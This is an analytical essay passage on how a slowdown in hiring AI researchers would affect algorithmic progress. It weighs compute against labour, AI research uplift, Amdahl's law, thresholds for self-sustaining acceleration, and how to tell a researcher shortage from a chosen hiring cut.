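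But series that all grow exponentially are easy to fit, and Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI's share of the country's computing power stayed constant. They give reasons to doubt that assumption. Nvidia's revenue, a rough guide to the computing power used for AI, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The weight also reflects research firms that spend mostly on people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has the same problem, since its weight of 0.7 is labour's share of all American spending on research and development.

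Estimates based on AI research itself give researchers less weight. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the computing power behind 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and the skill of each model's authors. They found that research with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, should be about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research. Equipment and software take about 6% of university research spending in science and engineering. Five times that is 30%, which would leave researchers a weight of about 0.7. The models date from a period when experiments were cheap by today's standards.

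Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing made up 59% of the total. That share rises to about 75% if they count only research staff but include their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs. The two figures average 67%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

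| Source | Researchers' weight | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.8 | Pay in American research services |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.7 | Pay in all American research and development |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.25–0.41 | OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | about 0.33 | Cost of training models |

The best available estimate of human researchers' weight in algorithmic progress at a frontier laboratory is about a third in 2024, and it may have fallen since. Suppose Anthropic's roughly 3,000 technical staff cost $1.5 million each, or $4.5 billion a year, and between a quarter and a half of its computing bill of close to $40 billion pays for research. Researchers would then account for 18–31% of combined spending on staff and research computing. These shares reflect what a laboratory believes its inputs are worth, so they equal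 the true weights only if that belief is right.

The other parts of the equation are no easier to estimate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) review estimation methods in *Estimating Idea Production*. The simplest divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of inputs to get λ/β. It is hard to know which inputs to count. A chess program improves through its own developers' work, but also through ideas from other game-playing programs and faster computers for testing. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure of inputs explained the data significantly better than assuming that research effort had no effect (λ = 0). The data are often too poor to show how much research matters, so this result doesn't mean that research is useless.

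For AI, the answer depends heavily on whom you count. On Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's staff grew 2.3x a year after 2022. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and rivals, and the ten companies that Zeki Data follows grew by 23% a year. The table shows the steady state after researcher growth falls to 5% a year. In every row, experimental compute grows 3.7x a year throughout, and λ/β is set so that progress is 3x a year before the levelling-off.

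| Researchers' weight | Progress afterwards, if researchers had been growing 2.3x a year | Progress afterwards, if they had been growing 23% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6x | 2.9x |
| 0.33 | 2.3x | 2.8x |
| 0.67 | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| 0.8 | 1.4x | 2.2x |

A slower-growing workforce has less growth to lose, but the loss in the last column is still larger than the change in hiring might suggest, because getting the same 3x progress from slower-growing inputs implies a higher return to research. At a weight of 0.33, a levelling-off would reduce the continuous growth rate by somewhere between almost nothing and a quarter.

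### Whether computing power can replace researchers

The production function above assumes a middling degree of replaceability, in which each input keeps a constant weight however scarce it becomes. Whitfill and Wu tested this assumption with a more general equation:

F = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, γ sets the weights, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. The production function used so far is the case σ = 1. When σ is above 1, abundant computing power can make up for a shortage of researchers. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, so the scarcer one holds research back. When it is 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power and cannot use more.

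The table shows the effect of σ when the workforce has stopped growing and only experimental compute increases. The two inputs start with equal weights.

| σ | Effort when compute grows 10-fold | Effort when compute grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories respond by buying so much more computing that its share of their spending rises, they are treating it as a replacement for people. This test gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

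Whitfill and Wu then replaced experimental compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its biggest model, because researchers need larger experiments to find out what works at full scale as models grow. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher, even though computation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

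The two results have opposite implications for a levelling-off. If computing power replaces researchers as easily as the first result suggests, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of researchers by buying more computing power. If researchers and frontier-scale experiments are strict complements, whichever grows more slowly limits the rate of progress. When researchers are the scarcer input, a fall in their growth to 5% a year would cut steady-state progress to about 5% a year, but when experiments are scarcer, the fall would have no effect until the number of experiments per researcher rose enough to make researchers scarce.

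Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they admit that the second result could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also looks doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10%.

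The first result is fragile too. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error so large that the true value could be below 1. A different way of calculating computing prices gave 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. Using only DeepMind, which has the best pay data, they found 2.30 in the first version and almost exactly 0 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

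If research labour and computing power are only mildly complementary, a levelling-off of the workforce would not change much for a long time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the reverse case, in which computing power is fixed and research labour becomes unlimited. At a σ of about 0.83, progress could speed up about 30-fold before the fixed computing power prevented further acceleration. If labour and computing power have equal weights, the same arithmetic implies that a fixed workforce with unlimited computing power could in principle also make progress about 30 times faster. Laboratories that stopped adding researchers would lose some of the benefit of new chips but would be far from that ceiling for years.

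### The case that experiments are the real limit

Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their main model. In that model, efficiency depends only on experimental compute and past progress, so slower hiring would have no effect on progress. They justify this by saying that computing power is plausibly the main bottleneck and that the assumption simplifies the mathematics.

Researchers' daily work gives the claim some support. Someone with a promising idea for training a large model has to test it. Small tests can mislead, and large ones use many chips for a long time. If ten researchers already compete for the same cluster, an eleventh mostly lengthens the queue. Laboratories also spend most of their research budgets on computing, which is consistent with the claim. Capital responds to demand more readily than a workforce does. In the model of Besiroglu and colleagues, a field that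 relies more on computing power attracts more investment in computing, which makes its scientists more productive and raises long-run growth.

Whitfill and colleagues' evidence does not test the claim, however. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the length of the tasks a model can complete rises steadily with the computing power used to train it. This result concerns the use of existing algorithms, and they acknowledge that other theoretical models would predict the same pattern.

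Researchers can also save computing power by choosing better ideas, designing experiments that answer several questions, and using small runs to decide which large ones to skip. OpenAI spent between a quarter and two-fifths of its research budget on people in 2024, which it would have had little reason to do if its progress depended only on chips. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company may pay researchers highly to keep them from rivals, and it might divide its budget badly. Still, computing power per employee at OpenAI grew by more than half each year after 2022, on Ho and Whitfill's figures. If people were already waiting for chips, that should have shortened their wait unless experiments grew just as fast.

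The main disagreement is therefore over how many chips a convincing experiment needs. If small experiments predict results at the frontier, a large stock of chips allows many tests, and researchers who can design good ones become scarce. If only near-frontier experiments are convincing, chips stay scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves its full role to future work, so the question was still open in October 2026.

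Experiments could be a better way to settle how well computing power can substitute for researchers than more statistics on four companies. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both the number of researchers and the computing power, but admit that this would be expensive. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. The answers would be opinions, but they would be informed by making this trade-off every week.

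### When money, computing power and hiring slow together

The calculations so far assume that experimental compute keeps growing at more than 3x a year while hiring slows. If hiring slows because money is short, compute is unlikely to keep growing that fast, since the same investors pay for both. Whitfill and colleagues make this point in defending their simpler model. If compute and staff growth slow by the same proportion, progress slows by that proportion too, however much weight the model gives researchers.

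The table uses Ho and Whitfill's values, with a weight of 0.33 on researchers. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, a common measure of the total input to a model's capabilities. Training compute grows as fast as experimental compute in every row.

| | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.0x | 11x |
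| Researcher growth falls from 2.3x to 5% | 2.3x | 8.6x |
| Compute growth falls from 3.7x to 1.9x | 2.0x | 3.8x |
| Both | 1.5x | 2.9x |

In this model the separate losses add up, in continuous terms. If computing power can replace researchers more easily than the model assumes, a joint slowdown does more damage than the two separate losses combined, because a laboratory short of one input can no longer make up for it with the other. Under strict complementarity, the slower input would set the pace of algorithmic progress, and a second slowdown would add nothing to that loss. A slowdown in computing power would still hurt, because fewer chips also mean smaller final training runs.

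A compute slowdown would therefore slow progress much more than a hiring slowdown of similar size. Whitfill and colleagues calculated that halving the growth of computing power would cut growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete by about 45% if staff kept growing at 1.6x a year, and by 50% if researchers did not matter. Using the weights that Ho and Whitfill found would raise the first figure to about 48%. Based on OpenAI's own projections, in which computing growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. METR has since measured faster growth in task length than they assumed, so both dates are probably too late, but slower computing growth would still cause a delay in the same way.

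In an investment bust, a laboratory would keep its chips and most of its staff, and a fixed budget would still buy somewhat more computing power each year as chips improved. Algorithmic progress would therefore be slightly faster than if inputs stopped growing, in which case it would fall from 3x to about 1.7x a year within twelve months if β is 1. The slowdown from a bust would be visible much sooner than one from a shortage of researchers, which could stay within measurement error for years in a field with plenty of chips.

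## Whether AI assistance can replace growth in researchers

AI tools could offset a slowdown in hiring by letting each researcher do more. Effective research labour measures the two together. It is the number of researchers, L, multiplied by uplift, u, the factor by which AI tools multiply a human researcher's output:

effective research labour = L × u

If a laboratory whose research staff has been growing by 60% a year starts hiring only to replace people who leave, uplift from AI must grow by 60% a year to keep effective labour on its old path. If staff still grew by 5% a year, uplift would have to grow by 52% a year.

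Uplift has to keep growing while hiring stays low. A tool that doubled everyone's output once would replace about 18 months of hiring at 1.6x a year, and effective labour would then fall behind again. The table shows the factor by which uplift must grow. The first growth rate is Zeki Data's figure for ten leading companies, and the last is OpenAI's staff growth after 2022.

| Years after hiring stops | Staff had grown 23% a year | Staff had grown 1.6x a year | Staff had grown 2.3x a year |
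|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 1.6x | 2.3x |
| 3 | 1.9x | 4.1x | 12x |
| 5 | 2.8x | 10x | 64x |

AI could plausibly make up for the loss of 23% growth, but a 64-fold gain in five years would require AI to do nearly all of the research.

### How much research AI already does

Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories, which report on themselves and have commercial reasons to present their tools as powerful. Campbell (2026) reports the best-known figure, from an Anthropic index, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot see which tasks Claude leads. In its own post on the index,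 Anthropic gives the figure as less than 1% for February 2026 and 26% for August, and notes that its models did the rating.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June.

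An hour of an agent's time is worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. If the two were equal, OpenAI's effective research labour would already be about four times its human labour. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Agents have replaced some human work outright, though. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

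Spending on agents has grown fastest. OpenAI's median researcher by agent use now uses more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. In a September post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the company's chart, in which this figure stays near zero in February, reaches about $150 by June and climbs steeply from late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that this spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

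That pace cannot last long. Twelve more doublings would raise $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew only 4.6-fold in a year.

Spending on agents also has diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so the point at which their progress stopped is uncertain.

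### How much more researchers produce

The amount of code written has risen far more than any careful estimate of the gain in productivity. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real productivity gain is unclear. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

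Independent studies of technical workers give lower figures. In 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers less productive. Technical workers it surveyed in early 2026 estimated their own gain at 1.4–2x. If the productivity multiplier was about 1x in early 2025, it grew by 40–100% in roughly a year, a range that includes the 60% needed to replace workforce growth of 1.6x a year. But the two studies used different methods and participants, and neither sampled only AI researchers.

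Surveys also tend to mislead. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. This doubt applies most to the highest figure, a 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported from Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. Cunningham and colleagues call that figure very likely an overestimate.

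Even if the 4x figure were right, research would speed up by less than 4x. In the idea production function, multiplying researchers' output by u multiplies the speed of progress by u^(α×λ), where α is the researchers' weight and λ accounts for duplicated effort. With α = 1/3 and no duplicated effort (λ = 1), a 4x uplift makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an 8x uplift.

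Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. Redwood doubts this and estimates that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast.

The disagreement is about the researchers' weight in the formula. Anthropic's estimate, read as a 40x uplift, implies a weight of about 0.19, and Redwood's implies 0.43. Anthropic's spending on staff and research computing suggests a weight of 0.18–0.31, which is closer to its own estimate. But spending shares are poor evidence about changes this large, because a 40x uplift would change how a laboratory divides its budget.

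### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

AI could do more than replace new researchers. Each generation of models might speed up research enough to make the next generation arrive sooner, even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it happens if

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

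They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Across past models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute raised the score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms raise it by the same amount. With their estimate of about 1 for the return to research, the condition becomes

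gain in research effort per point > 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%

Raising the index by one point through better algorithms takes about 15% more efficiency, which requires about 15% more research effort at a return of 1. If the new model adds at least that much effort, the loop sustains itself.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no uplift and that Opus 4.8 gave the reported 4x. Since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4, the gain was about 9% per point, below the threshold.

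The true gain was probably well below 9%. If the METR survey is a better guide than Anthropic's, the gain was 2–4% per point. Uplift also raises only the human part of research effort, so if researchers have a weight of one-third, even a 4x uplift adds only about 3% to total effort per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports published estimates of the return to research ranging from about 0.8 for chess programs to 1.9 for language models. These would put the threshold between 8% and 19%, and the low end is below the 9% estimate. The gain per point also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out AI passing the threshold soon.

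AI assistance can replace growth in researchers much more easily than it can produce self-sustaining acceleration, because computing power can keep growing. If the index rises 15 points a year, close to the pace between those two Claude models, uplift has to rise by only 3.2% per point to replace 1.6x annual growth in researchers.

| Gain in researchers' output per index point | What it corresponds to |
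|---|---|
| 1.4% | Needed to replace staff growth of 23% a year |
| 2.1% | Low end of METR's survey |
| 3.2% | Needed to replace staff growth of 1.6x a year |
| 4.4% | High end of METR's survey |
| 5.7% | Needed to replace staff growth of 2.3x a year |
| 9% | Reported by Anthropic's staff |

AI assistance may therefore be improving fast enough to replace moderate hiring, but probably not hiring at the fastest-growing laboratories. This comparison assumes survey answers measure research output and that each additional point is worth as much as the last.

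### Tasks that only humans can do

Suppose that a research project consists of 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of deciding what to test and judging the results. AI makes the coding ten times as fast but cannot help with the decisions. The project now takes 55 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.8x. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 50 hours, so uplift could never exceed 2x. In general, if AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor s,

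uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

However fast AI becomes, uplift cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − a), where a is the share of the work that AI speeds up. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Once AI is very fast, uplift can grow only if the human-only share shrinks. For uplift to grow by 60% a year, that share must fall by a factor of 1.6 every year, for example from 50% to under 5% in five years. People would have to hand over some of the judgement as well as the code, which may already have begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

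The example is too strict in one respect. It assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions, but researchers with cheap coding can run more experiments and think less carefully about each one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the AI policy centre GovAI, allows for this with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. With unlimited AI labour, research output can then rise to at most

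(1 ÷ human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the researchers would produce alone. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, a value he takes from an existing economic model of AI.

| Human-only share of tasks | AI ten times as fast, fixed proportions | Unlimited AI labour, fixed proportions | Unlimited AI labour, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1.3x | 1.4x | 2.2x |
| 50% | 1.8x | 2x | 5.9x |
| 25% | 3.1x | 4x | 35x |
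| 10% | 5.3x | 10x | 370x |

The first row shows what would follow if Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's research without supervision and gave no help with the rest.

The last column requires far more AI labour than laboratories have. AI must therefore become both more capable, meaning that it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient, meaning that it produces more research per unit of computing power on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone would leave research limited by the tasks that only humans can do. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour does not increase.

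The paper estimates both rates of improvement, assuming that neither computing power nor the number of researchers grows. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both efficiency and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on output. The central estimate for efficiency is a 2.1-fold increase, barely enough, while the ceiling rises about 11-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations that Tadepalli ran with different plausible inputs. He warns that the 49% figure is not a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence.

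The capability estimate is based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. It assumes that a model can do every task below a certain length and none above it. By this calculation, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But METR's tasks have clear right answers and choosing a research direction does not, so the share of work that only humans can do probably shrinks more slowly.

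The efficiency estimate could instead be too low. It compares efficiency gains across the industry with staff growth of about 2.4x a year at the frontier laboratories. If the relevant workforce grew by only 23% a year, the same gains would imply more than a 20-fold improvement per doubling of research. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which could limit research no matter how many tasks AI learns to do.

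### Which comes first

If AI takes over most research tasks before hiring slows, a later shortage of researchers will matter little. Forecasts suggest hiring will reach a limit around 2029 or the early 2030s. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Both have an interest in AI's success, and a target is weak evidence of when something will happen. But partial automation can also make up for lost hiring. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before AI can do all of it.

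If hiring slows first, uplift makes up only part of the loss. Suppose staff had been growing 1.6x a year, hiring stops, and uplift grows by 20% a year. After five years, effective labour would be 2.5 times its starting level instead of 10.5 times. If researchers have a weight of one-third and computing power grows as before, total research effort would be about 62% of what it would have been. Slower research would also mean weaker AI assistants, which would slow research further. This feedback is limited because, on the estimate Tadepalli uses, more than half of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete came from additional computing power.

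Companies could also hire fewer researchers because AI does the work. At $600 a day, a researcher's agents cost about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, a tenth of the average share award at OpenAI in 2025. For the heaviest tenth of users, agents cost at least $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year, which is more than that award. These are customer prices, so running the agents costs OpenAI less. A research manager can already ask whether to spend another $1 million on a new colleague or on agents for the existing team.

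So far, the laboratories have expanded both their staff and their use of AI. Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold over the year in which Claude came to lead a quarter of its research, and OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff in 2026. This fits the two-task example. While people do the work that limits a project, AI makes each person more valuable, so a company with enough money and chips wants to hire more people. Demand for researchers would fall only when AI could do the limiting tasks too, or when extra research was no longer worth its cost. Demand for beginners could fall much sooner, since they tend to do the tasks that AI does best. Laboratories already hire proportionally fewer of them.

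### Telling a shortage from a choice

A company's research headcount may stop growing because it cannot find more researchers or because it does not want more, and the two causes have opposite consequences for progress. Headcount alone does not show which cause is at work, but other data could.

| Evidence | Researchers are scarce | Companies want fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay compared with similar jobs | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
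| Research vacancies | Stay open longer | Become fewer |
| Qualified applicants per post | Fall | Rise |
| Entry requirements | Loosen | Stay the same or tighten |
| What managers think twice as many researchers would add | A lot | Little |

No single row is decisive. Pay could rise for a few leading researchers while companies stopped hiring everyone else, so the data must be split by seniority and type of work. Cunningham and colleagues ask the laboratories to break down their staff this way. Vacancies are easier to observe. Epoch AI's daily archive of job openings at OpenAI and Anthropic should show how long each research job is advertised, although a company may leave an advertisement up after filling the job.

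A manager might expect little from more researchers because AI agents already do the work, or because the existing staff are waiting for chips. Also asking what twice the computing power would add helps to separate these explanations. If the manager expects it to add a great deal, chips are probably the constraint.

A company would spend more on agents if it were short of researchers, but also if it preferred agents to them, so spending alone is a poor signal of either. If researchers' pay rises along with spending on agents, the company is probably short of researchers, whereas if pay falls as that spending rises, it is probably replacing them.

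OpenAI argues that the law should require AI companies to publicly track how far AI has taken over their research. Its own figure is 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, but that ratio can rise either because agents work more or because fewer people work. Publishing the number of researchers every year, using a fixed definition, would show which had happened.
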